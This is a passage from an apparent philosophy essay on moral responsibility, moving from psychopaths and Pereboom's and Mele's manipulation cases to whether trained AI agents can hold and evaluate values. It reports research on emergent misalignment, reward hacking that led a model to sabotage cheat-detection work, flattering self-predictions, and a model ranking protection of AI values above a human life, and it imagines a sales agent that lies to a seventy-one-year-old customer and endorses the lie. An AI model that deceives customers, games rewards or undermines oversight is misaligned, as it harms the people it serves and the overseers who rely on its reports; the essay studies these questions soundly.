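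Levy admits that this doesn't apply to successful psychopaths who plan well, and it may not apply to many other psychopaths. A swindler who takes a widow's savings by promising her a comfortable old age has to understand her plans well enough to exploit them.

### A divided verdict

The table shows how these philosophers judge the idealised psychopath.

| | Is he cruel? | Is it fitting to resent him? |
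|---|---|---|
| Scanlon, Smith and Talbert | Yes | Yes |
| Watson | Yes | No |
| Nelkin | No | No |

Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, so a psychopath can be responsible in one sense but not another. If a psychopath has a stable set of cares, his callousness is attributable to him and we can despise him for it. He is at best partly answerable for a robbery. He can explain why he preferred robbing the shop to going without a beer, but he can't weigh the shopkeeper's fear against the beer if he doesn't see her fear as a reason. Since Shoemaker makes accountability depend on empathy, a psychopath who has none isn't accountable, and anger at him is inappropriate.

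A lack of empathy might prevent someone from seeing that another person's fear is a reason to stop, or it might leave him able to see the reason but unmoved by it. The second sounds like ordinary callousness, which nobody accepts as an excuse. Shoemaker's argument depends on the first, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour it. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, doubts that Shoemaker has good enough grounds for separating three kinds of responsibility by the capacities they require. But even someone who agrees with Talbert about resentment can find the distinction useful. For example, a woman whose brother is a psychopath might reasonably decide that he is a horrible man and that there is no point in waiting for him to be sorry.

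### JoJo and the psychopath

JoJo and the idealised psychopath both know that they are hurting people, do it willingly and feel no guilt. Talbert thinks this is enough to make both fitting targets of resentment, while Wolf would exempt both from blame because neither can see what is wrong with what he does.

The psychopath and JoJo both fail to see that what they do is wrong, but for different reasons. The psychopath has probably heard all his life that hurting people is wrong, and it has never meant anything to him. JoJo may never have heard it, and Faraci and Shoemaker think he could still learn it. Wolf's argument for exemption therefore fits the idealised psychopath better than it fits JoJo, though there may be no real person like that psychopath.

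JoJo is also easier to accuse of contempt than the psychopath is. He has ideas about rank, loyalty and what people owe each other, and he believes that a peasant who bows too slowly deserves to suffer. This is a judgement about the peasant's standing, the kind Nelkin said the psychopath could not make. So JoJo can be cruel even by her standard. His cruelty depends on an outlook he had to learn, which his father chose to teach him.

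## Manipulated and designed agents

Jo chose an education that would make his son JoJo like himself, and the Lord's Resistance Army shaped Dominic Ongwen for its own purposes. Many people feel that this deliberate shaping matters to who is responsible. If Jo gave JoJo his values, perhaps Jo is the one to blame when JoJo acts on them. But a boy who became equally cruel through a series of accidents would have had as little say in what he became, and he might find it just as hard to see what is wrong with torture. To test whether the planner makes a difference, philosophers have invented cases in which one person controls another's values completely.

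### Professor Plum

In Derk Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Each time, earlier causes make his decision inevitable.

| | Why Plum reasons so selfishly |
|---|---|
| Case 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish just before he decides |
| Case 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him in advance to weigh reasons this way |
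| Case 3 | His family and community trained him this way when he was too young to prevent it |
| Case 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true |

Plum meets the conditions that most compatibilists set for responsibility. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom specifies that even in Case 1, Plum's desire to kill fits his second-order desires, and that Plum sometimes acts on moral reasons when the selfish ones are weak. The desire is also resistible. Pereboom imagines that the neuroscientists measure selfishness in units and calculate that 15 will be just enough to make Plum kill White. If Plum had heard that morning about a large pay rise, 16 units would have been needed, and he would have let White live.

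The argument runs as follows:

1. In Case 1, Plum is not responsible for killing White.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility changes between Case 1 and Case 2, between Case 2 and Case 3, or between Case 3 and Case 4.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases.
5. If determinism is true, such factors determine everyone's decisions, so nobody is responsible for anything.

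By responsibility, Pereboom means deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good.

In an earlier version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's states, moment to moment, and critics objected that this left him hardly an agent. Pereboom introduced the button in reply. He points out that a bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, still thinks that direct manipulation takes away more than Plum's freedom. But even if Buckareff is right about the button, the argument could start from Case 2, where nobody interferes with Plum once he is grown up.

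### Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument starts even earlier in life. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes his story of Diana, a goddess who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Suppose the event is the death of Ernie's uncle, whom Ernie poisons for his money.

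1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for killing his uncle.
2. Ernie does not differ, in any way that matters to responsibility, from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Mele is agnostic about whether determinism rules out responsibility. John Martin Fischer rejects the first premise. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines that Ernie's parents conceive him in the usual way, but with a definite plan for what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their plan is irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for what he does then.

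Diana's involvement seems to make no difference to whether Ernie is to blame. In an otherwise identical universe without Diana, the same zygote could form by chance. The man who grew from it would have the same childhood and thoughts as Ernie, and would poison his uncle for the same reasons. It is hard to believe that only one of these two men is to blame. Someone might say that neither is, but that would be an objection to determinism rather than to Diana's involvement.

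It would be outrageous for Diana to blame Ernie, and that may seem to be why she matters. Patrick Todd made this point with a God who designs a murderer and then blames him. Todd argued that the best explanation of why God's blame is outrageous is that the murderer isn't blameworthy. But then it would be equally wrong for anyone else to blame him, and De Marco and Cyr report Matt King's reply that blame from the designer is particularly wrong. A simpler explanation is that the designer helped to cause the murder. The uncle's widow can still blame Ernie, because she did not help to cause it.

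### Running the cases backwards

Michael McKenna accepts Pereboom's claim that the four cases are alike and uses it against him. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, starts from Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary adult who can feel remorse, resent an insult and care what others think of him. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism shouldn't assume that this man is not responsible, because that is the very question in dispute. If nothing important changes between the cases, she shouldn't assume it about Case 1 either. McKenna doesn't claim to have proved that Plum is responsible, only that it isn't clear that he is not. (In a 2004 paper he went further. He argued that someone whom others manipulate in adulthood can be fully responsible for what he does afterwards, though not for the character he does it from.)

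Pereboom replies that if Case 1 strikes an undecided person as obvious and Case 4 doesn't, she should let Case 1 guide her judgment about Case 4. McKenna admits that Case 1 counts for something, but thinks that real lives count at least as much. He describes a woman who, as a child, watched a parent die slowly during an early and brutal form of chemotherapy, and came to believe that life should not be squandered. She didn't choose the experience that gave her this value, but most people would regard her as free and responsible when she acts on it.

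Her case is good evidence that people can be responsible for acting on values they did not choose. It is weaker evidence about Case 1, because she had years to think about what she had seen, whereas Plum had no chance to think about the button. This suggests that the four cases are not alike.

### Values that bypass judgement

Mele looks for the difference in how people acquire their values. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, quote his example of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean can't persuade Beth to work harder, so he hires brainwashers, who erase her values overnight and replace them with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it.

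Any version of the deep self view that considers only the agent's present psychology must treat the two women alike. Harry Frankfurt accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* quotes him as saying that a person is responsible for what she does with a new character that a manipulator has given her. Mele disagrees. He calls a value *compelled* if the person can't get rid of it and did not arrange to have it herself. He thinks a compelled value is not authentically hers and that she is not autonomous when she acts on it. On this view, autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values, just as whether a burn is a sunburn depends on what caused it. Two burns may look exactly the same even if the sun caused only one of them.

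The manipulator is not essential. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, one of the gentlest people on earth until an electromagnetic storm changes her values while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, and does so. If Natalie isn't responsible, the reason can't be that someone used her. Her case fits the experiments on manipulation, in which bypassing had the largest effect.

Bypassing is harder to apply to children. Nobody bypassed Ernie's judgement, because he had none when Diana made him, and JoJo had little as a small boy. Mele allows for this by counting values as compelled if someone engineers them before the agent can control his own mind at all and he can't get rid of them later. This makes JoJo's responsibility depend partly on what he can do as an adult, which is the starting point of Wolf's theory.

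### Why Wolf ignores the source

Wolf's condition concerns only what an agent can do now, so who gave the agent its values or abilities doesn't matter. Suppose neuroscientists secretly gave JoJo the ability to see what is wrong with torture but left him free to ignore it. If he then had a prisoner tortured, it would be absurd for him to plead that the ability wasn't his because someone else had installed it. He would be to blame in a way that, according to Wolf, he was not before the change.

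Mele's case of Chuck and Sally is harder for Wolf. Chuck enjoys killing people. Years ago he had doubts about torturing animals, but he freely trained himself out of them. Psychologists then copy his values into the kindly Sally while she sleeps, and the next afternoon she murders a neighbour. Most people blame Chuck for his murders but not Sally for hers. If neither of them can now see any reason against killing, Wolf's view seems to excuse both. Wolf can answer that Chuck, unlike Sally, is to blame for destroying his own ability to see such reasons, as a man who drinks before driving is to blame for being drunk at the wheel.

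The reverse case is more awkward for Wolf's view. Suppose the psychologists give Chuck the values Sally used to have, and he spends the next day helping at a hospice. He is now doing the right thing for the right reasons, so on Wolf's view he deserves praise, but many people would give the credit to the psychologists. I suspect they are partly reacting to how new these values are, because if Chuck were still helping at the hospice ten years later, it would seem ungenerous to keep giving the psychologists the credit.

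Plum is a borderline case for Wolf because he has some ability to act on moral reasons. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that the neuroscientists mask his rational abilities rather than remove them, just as thick packing foam keeps a dropped wine glass from breaking although the glass is still fragile. Wolf can then excuse Plum because the button prevents him from using his abilities. But she has to explain why an ordinary selfish mood doesn't mask a person's abilities too. This is the old problem of distinguishing Rose, who could have marked the exams, from Tony, who could not have done better.

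### Are engineered agents exempt?

If compelled values undermine responsibility, machines seem to be in a worse position than JoJo. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot's history would prevent it from being responsible even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires. In their earlier paper they suppose, for the sake of argument, that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. Their reasoning is roughly this:

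1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on a compelled value.
3. Every robot needs some built-in goal, such as a reward to maximise, since without one it would do nothing and learn nothing.
4. The robot did not choose this goal and can't get rid of it, so the goal is compelled.
5. So the robot is not responsible for actions that stem from the goal, however much it learns later.

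One objection is that genes and upbringing also determine people's characters. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that responsibility depends on the kind of process that formed an agent's character, not on whether something outside the agent determined it. They describe a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He works as a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, rethinks his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could abandon its built-in goals in this way.

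Ordinary education is a problem for this reply. Parents might teach a girl to be kind before she can judge whether kindness is worth anything. At forty, she couldn't become indifferent to a crying child even if she tried. Her kindness fits Mele's definition of a compelled value, but it would be unreasonable to deny her credit for it. Babies are also born with goals that they did not choose and mostly can't abandon, such as avoiding pain and staying close to whoever feeds them. Hakli and Mäkelä can't object that evolution, unlike an engineer, has no intentions, because they say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. So premises 3 and 4 are true of people as well as robots.

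The soldier's son could change because he could still notice suffering and ask whether his father had been right. Hakli and Mäkelä describe their imaginary robot as able to reflect on its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them. If it really can, it can do what the soldier's son did. If its built-in goal always prevents it from using this ability, it lacks responsibility because it can't reflect on and revise its values, not because engineers made it.

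Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can't be responsible because they rely on human goals and values that designers build into them. But a nurse is still responsible for falsifying a chart, even though she works towards goals that the hospital sets. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that an artificial agent could develop its character freely if it changed itself in line with its own stable values, rather than because programmers intervened. But JoJo would also pass this test if he trained himself not to flinch at executions, since that change would fit his own stable values.

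How an agent was engineered may still be evidence of whether it can question its values. Parents have only rough control over what their children come to value, and children also learn from friends, books and strangers. A company could control almost everything a machine learns from, test thousands of versions and keep the most obedient. We would have good reason to suspect that such a machine couldn't question what its makers wanted it to value, but we would have to check, just as we would with JoJo.

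### How a language model gets its values

Developers train language models rather than writing values into them as a list of rules. While the model learns to predict the next word, the training software slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside it after each bad prediction. The training text includes sermons, court judgments, fraudsters' emails and racist pamphlets, and a model at this stage can continue any of them in the same style. It has learned a great deal about what people value but has no settled tendency to act on one set of values.

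The developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that on ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. Sekatskaya points out that the raters are usually not experts in ethics, and that a confident tone or neat formatting can sway them. A model may therefore learn to please people rather than to be honest with them.

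Some developers also use written principles. Anthropic trains its model Claude with a long document it calls a constitution, using it to write training examples and to grade answers. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the values it recommends, and favours good judgement over strict rules. In it, Anthropic also discusses whether these values could be Claude's own. It writes that "everyone's character comes from somewhere" and hopes that Claude's actions and attitudes can be "a coherent, rational, and endorsed expression of who Claude is."

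The remark about character fairly answers the claim that training alone makes a value someone else's. But the deep self view requires coherence and endorsement, and JoJo's cruelty is also a coherent and endorsed expression of who he is. The word "rational" could rule JoJo out, but only if it covers seeing what is wrong with cruelty as well as reasoning consistently. Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the document helped produce the endorsement.

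Explaining reasons makes this look more like education than brainwashing. However, the training software adjusts the model's numbers whether or not the model has, in any sense, found the reasons convincing. Mele might therefore say that training bypasses its judgement. The same is true of much of what parents do with a two-year-old, and what matters in both cases is whether the result is an agent that can later assess what it learned. (Whether a model's trained tendencies are values at all is a question for the next section.)

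### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can repeat a language model's training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with JoJo's upbringing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code and received a reply containing an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the examples was about ethics or politics.

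The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of these questions, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned. The model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and admiration for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The researchers also trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not develop the wider problem, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. It apparently mattered that the first model learned to produce code that would harm someone who hadn't asked for it. Similarly, a boy who learns to pick locks from a burglar may pick up a disregard for other people's property that he wouldn't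 learn from a locksmith.

Later studies found the effect with other kinds of training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with morally dubious characters in its original training text. The model's answers got worse when they strengthened the pattern and improved when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model almost completely.

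The effect can also arise without anyone choosing harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned the reward. When it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. In another run, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

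These experiments are the closest there is to a measured case of a bad upbringing. They show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover, but it is less clear that such training removes an ability. Most of the first model's answers were still acceptable, and the quick recovery at OpenAI suggests that the model had kept what it learned about decent behaviour. In Turyn's terms, the training may have masked an ability without destroying it. But researchers caused the recovery, so it doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself, as Wolf's account requires.

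### The sales agent

Suppose a company sells repair plans for household boilers and uses an artificial agent to talk to its customers online. The company built the agent by training an ordinary language model further on many thousands of sales conversations, scoring each conversation 1 if the customer bought a plan and 0 if not. Nobody told the agent to lie, but customers bought more often when a message contained a convenient falsehood, so the training made such messages more and more likely.

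One of the agent's customers is Mrs Okafor, who is seventy-one. The agent looks up the manufacturer's guarantee on her boiler and sees that it has four years left. It tells her that the guarantee has run out and that a breakdown this winter could cost her £2,000, so she pays £240 for a plan she doesn't need. An auditor later shows the agent the conversation and asks whether it should have said this. The agent says yes, because a good seller says whatever closes the deal and customers can check the facts for themselves. It adds that it would not want to be a different kind of seller.

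If we take its answers at face value, the agent closely resembles JoJo, since it did what it aimed to do and approves of having that aim. It also resembles Plum in Case 3, except that the company did not intend the result. Hakli and Mäkelä would exempt it because its goal is compelled. On Wolf's view, the scoring explains why it lies but doesn't settle whether it is responsible. Two agents could come out of this training with the same sales record and give the auditor the same answer. One might be able to see that it had wronged Mrs Okafor if it considered her side of the conversation, while the other might only ever treat her side as information about how to sell to her.

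## Do artificial agents have values of their own that they can evaluate?

When the auditor questioned it, the sales agent answered that it would not want to be a different kind of seller. This answer would be good evidence of a second-order volition if a person gave it, but a language model might give it only because it is a likely continuation of the conversation. We need to know whether the agent has desires before asking whether it can judge them.

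### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models never really act at all. In outline:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can make commitments, which means treating its actions as its own and being able to answer for them.
2. Only an agent with intrinsic intentionality and the ability to attribute actions to itself can make commitments.
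3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. When a woman looks into the yard and thinks "There's a dog", her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. Keshet calls this intentionality intrinsic because the thought means something to her. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

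Keshet only needs Premise 1 to mean that responsible agents must be capable of commitments, which is plausible. The premise would be too strong if it required every responsible action to express a commitment, since the nurse who didn't look at the label was responsible for not looking but wasn't committed to leaving it unread.

Most of the argument is for premise 3. Keshet, following the philosopher John Searle, holds that a model trained to predict words only processes symbols by rules, without understanding them. When the model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get different answers without the model choosing between them.

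Keshet is right about random draws, but this matters less than the title suggests. Developers can switch off the randomness so that the model always produces the most likely word, and that would hardly make it an agent. If the sales agent had a 97 per cent chance of lying to Mrs Okafor, we would want to know why the figure was so high, which the random draw doesn't explain.

The point about training is also weaker than it looks. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but people care about many other things. Likewise, a model that learned by predicting words may have acquired other abilities. If the sales agent looks up the wrong serial number, notices that the address doesn't match the customer's, and searches again, it is natural to say that it made a mistake about the boiler and corrected it, which a thermometer doesn't do.

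Functionalists would count this as evidence of belief, because they hold that a state's causes and effects make it a belief or a desire. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs wouldn't show that a system's states mean anything to the system. But most functionalists also care about how a system's internal states interact, so the reply doesn't refute them. If "means something to the system" requires consciousness, the argument depends on whether machines can be conscious, which the next section discusses. If it requires something else, Keshet needs to explain what that is and how we could tell that a machine lacks it.

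### Wanting to sell

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, consider four theories of desire. They conclude that machines can have desires according to three of them, and that nobody can yet rule out machine desires according to the fourth. The table applies the theories to the sales agent.

| Theory | What it is to want something | Does the agent want to sell repair plans? |
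|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Being disposed to do whatever one thinks will bring it about | Yes, if it changes its methods when others would sell more |
| Teleofunctionalist | Having an internal state whose function is to cause such behaviour | Probably, since learning or design can give a state a function |
| Reward | Having a learning system that treats the thing as a reward | During training, but perhaps not afterwards |
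| Phenomenological | Being disposed to feel pleased on coming to believe one has it | Only if it can have feelings |

One objection is that machines don't have real beliefs, and so can't want things in the functionalist's sense. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a definition of belief strict enough to exclude machines, such as one that requires beliefs to play a role in speech, would also exclude babies and adults who have lost their language to severe aphasia.

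The reward theory has an odd implication for language models. On this theory, a man wants his dance partner to smile if her smile strengthens whatever in his brain led to the step he just took. During training, a sale similarly strengthened whatever in the sales agent's model led to it. If the company stopped adjusting the model before deploying the agent, selling a plan to Mrs Okafor strengthened nothing. The theory then implies that the agent had lost its desire to sell by the time it started work, even though it pursues sales exactly as before. This seems to be a problem for the theory rather than evidence that the agent lost the desire.

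The functionalist answer depends on what the agent learned. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will adopt the reward as its goal. The sales agent may be disposed to close sales, or only to write the kind of message that used to close them. The company could test this with customers who leave as soon as anyone mentions repair bills. If the agent stops mentioning the bills and finds another way to sell, it wants sales in the functionalist's sense.

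### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger and colleagues use these theories to argue that a machine can be blameworthy. In their example, Travis is a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Stopping or turning round would take time, and his passengers aren't paying attention, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit. It detects a man in the same situation, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does it.

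If Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, it seems that Tesber should be too. The argument uses a theory that Arpaly developed with Timothy Schroeder:

1. An agent is blameworthy for what it does if the explanation is that it lacks a desire for something good, such as not killing people.
2. Tesber wants profit and has no desire to avoid killing people.
3. This lack explains why it ran the man over.
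4. So Tesber is blameworthy.

"Blameworthy" here has only the attributability sense, so the conclusion is that Tesber is ruthless, not that we should resent or punish it.

Step 3 needs some defence, since Tesber lacks countless desires and most of these absences explain nothing. Altehenger and colleagues borrow an example from Arpaly and Schroeder. Crops may fail because it didn't rain, but not because aliens didn't give everything on Earth eternal life, even though that would also have saved them. The difference is that it could easily have rained. Similarly, Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people.

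Altehenger and colleagues also use this point to answer the objection that their theory would make toddlers and dogs blameworthy. A toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so its absence doesn't explain what the toddler does. Hakli and Mäkelä would object that Tesber's engineers gave it its goal. The reply is that Tesber is still ruthless, just as Travis would be if evil neuroscientists had made him so. The taxi's history might make punishment unfair, but not make the taxi less ruthless.

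The answer to Hakli and Mäkelä is convincing, but the answer about toddlers is less so, because it makes Tesber's character depend on what its engineers could have done. If they had been unable to build a taxi with any other goal, Tesber would have run the man over for the same reason, but it would no longer count as ruthless.

A better explanation is that toddlers don't understand what death is. But nothing in the story suggests that Tesber does either. It may represent the man only as a source of delay. That would make it less like Travis than like Watson's Psychlops, a creature too simple to be malicious. The sales agent is a stronger candidate for indifference, because its underlying model learned from an enormous amount of writing about people, including accounts of what it is like to be cheated.

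### A test for commitment

A person's values are more than what she wants at the moment. We expect her to keep to them when it becomes difficult. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) turns this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a system.

In this test, a system performs optimally for its limits if no system with the same limits could do better at the goal. The limits can be anything that makes the goal harder to reach, such as a poor memory, hunger or a misleading sentence in a prompt. *Meta-reflection* is the capacity to keep performing optimally when the limits change, changing strategy if necessary. For example, a chess program may have a good rule of thumb for looking five moves ahead. If its owner gives it enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using the same rule when a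 better one is available, it lacks this capacity.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity for that goal. We can test for a commitment by making the goal harder or easier to reach and seeing whether the system adapts. One vegan might eat meat whenever a restaurant has nothing else, while another gives in only when she is starving on a desert island. The second is more committed if everything that would make her give in would also make the first give in. If one gives in to hunger and the other to social pressure, there may be no fact about which is more committed.

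Some language models pass simple versions of the test. When a user told GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, that three plus three is seven, it often agreed and apologised. Its successor, GPT-4, kept answering six. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that such models have real but limited commitments. Some image generators did worse. When a user asked for a room with no elephant, they drew a room with an elephant, and after the user complained, they apologised and drew another elephant.

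To be accountable, a system needs commitments strong enough that it fails only because of limits we would excuse or forgive. We may excuse a driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she keeps driving drunk, she should lose it, because she isn't a competent driver. Fleig-Goldstein thinks people will have to make new distinctions of this kind for machines, whose limits are often unlike ours. A system that can't improve would count as incompetent rather than wicked, so a JoJo who really couldn't learn would be exempt, as Wolf thinks.

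On this view, a toaster that orders more bread when it runs out has a weak commitment to making toast. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, and it is only a minor problem for the view, since nobody has to hold the toaster accountable. A more serious problem is a kleptomaniac who finds a new way to steal every time the shops improve their security. She passes the test for being committed to stealing, even if she hates it.

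Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the kleptomaniac is committed to honesty and that her compulsion limits this commitment, since she would stop stealing if a drug removed the compulsion. But a drug that removed an ordinary thief's greed would stop him too. We could classify her compulsion as a limit and his greed as a goal only if we already knew which desires each of them endorses. The test can therefore show how firmly a system pursues something, but not whether the system values it.

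### What models can report about themselves

An agent can't evaluate its desires without some way of finding out what they are, and several experiments suggest that language models have one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes one in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. In another, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give randomly chosen weights to the features of the options they chose between. For example, a model might learn to care twice as much about a flat's size as about its rent. The models could then report these weights accurately without having seen any of their own choices.

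The result about risk can be explained without assuming that the model examined itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model, or a single added pattern of activity, is enough to produce this kind of self-description. A push towards the idea of risk may make a model both choose risky options and describe itself as a risk-taker. The accurate weights are harder to explain this way.

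Lindsey also tested whether models notice changes to their internal activity by adding a pattern associated with a particular word and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. Models sometimes succeeded, but unreliably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the prompt states that half the trials contain no injection, so always answering yes would be wrong half the time. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while the model was processing some text, stopped the injection, and then asked about it. The model's most likely answer was still "no", but its intermediate layers contained signs that it had detected the injection. A model's denial therefore isn't good evidence that it registered nothing, though noticing an injected word is very different from knowing what one values.

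Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested something closer to this. They asked 12 models how they would behave in nine sets of tests, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared the predictions with what each model did. They also asked each model how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, and checked how well those answers predicted the model's own behaviour. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means the answers did not help predict behaviour.

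| What the model had to go on | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' predictions were no less accurate when the question didn't refer to the model itself. When the models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own prediction did. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. When given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The most advanced models in the study were not detectably better at describing themselves.

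These results can be consistent with the earlier ones, because Betley and Plunkett trained a single narrow tendency into each model, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about behaviour that varied across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict their own behaviour. This improved predictions of the behaviour the training covered, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

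People can be bad at introspection too. A manager who bullies her staff may sincerely believe that she is strict but fair. She is still to blame, and she could learn the truth by listening to them. A model can likewise learn from records of what it has done. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, the correlation rose to 0.19, although a separate model that read the same results did better (0.28). Poor introspection makes the sales agent's remark about what kind of seller it wants to be almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent is unable to evaluate its desires.

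### Values that change with the task

On the deep self view, an agent's values must also last longer than a single conversation. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money. They found that the choices were largely consistent, especially in larger models, and concluded that models have value systems.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between conditions. However, about 61 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two conditions, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another was typically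 about two and a half times as high in one condition as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did not do so for any region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task.

Other researchers have found more stability, but mostly by changing the wording of a question rather than the task. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording medical cases changed fewer than 9 per cent of three models' decisions on average, while repeating the same wording changed 3 per cent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording had a moderate effect on the values models reported but very little on decisions that involved those values. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave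 inconsistent answers to more than half the questions when asked each question five times, but the task was to predict which emoji went with a tweet, and a person with very firm values might also answer inconsistently.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. A speechwriter who works for two politicians can express different priorities on Monday and Tuesday without changing her own. It is less clear that a language model has preferences of its own, apart from those it expresses for a task. Even with no task, the models had a distinct pattern of preferences, which often differed more from the patterns they showed with tasks than those patterns differed from one another.

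If someone asked the sales agent's model to write a newspaper column about consumer rights, it might produce one that condemns what the agent did to Mrs Okafor. Watson identified a person's values with what she would say when calm and not deceiving herself, but it is hard to tell whether the column or the sales conversation comes closer to that.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, suggest a way round this by distinguishing a language model, which can support many characters, from an agent whose memories, beliefs about itself and goals together guide what it does. The sales agent could then have different values from the columnist, just as two people can. But the sales agent would need to remember its past conversations and treat them as its own to have a self of this kind. If it starts each conversation with no memory of the last, it needs the auditor's transcript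 to recognise that it lied to Mrs Okafor. Keshet is therefore right to ask whether models can treat actions as their own, but the answer depends partly on whether the developers give the agent a memory.

### Strong evaluation

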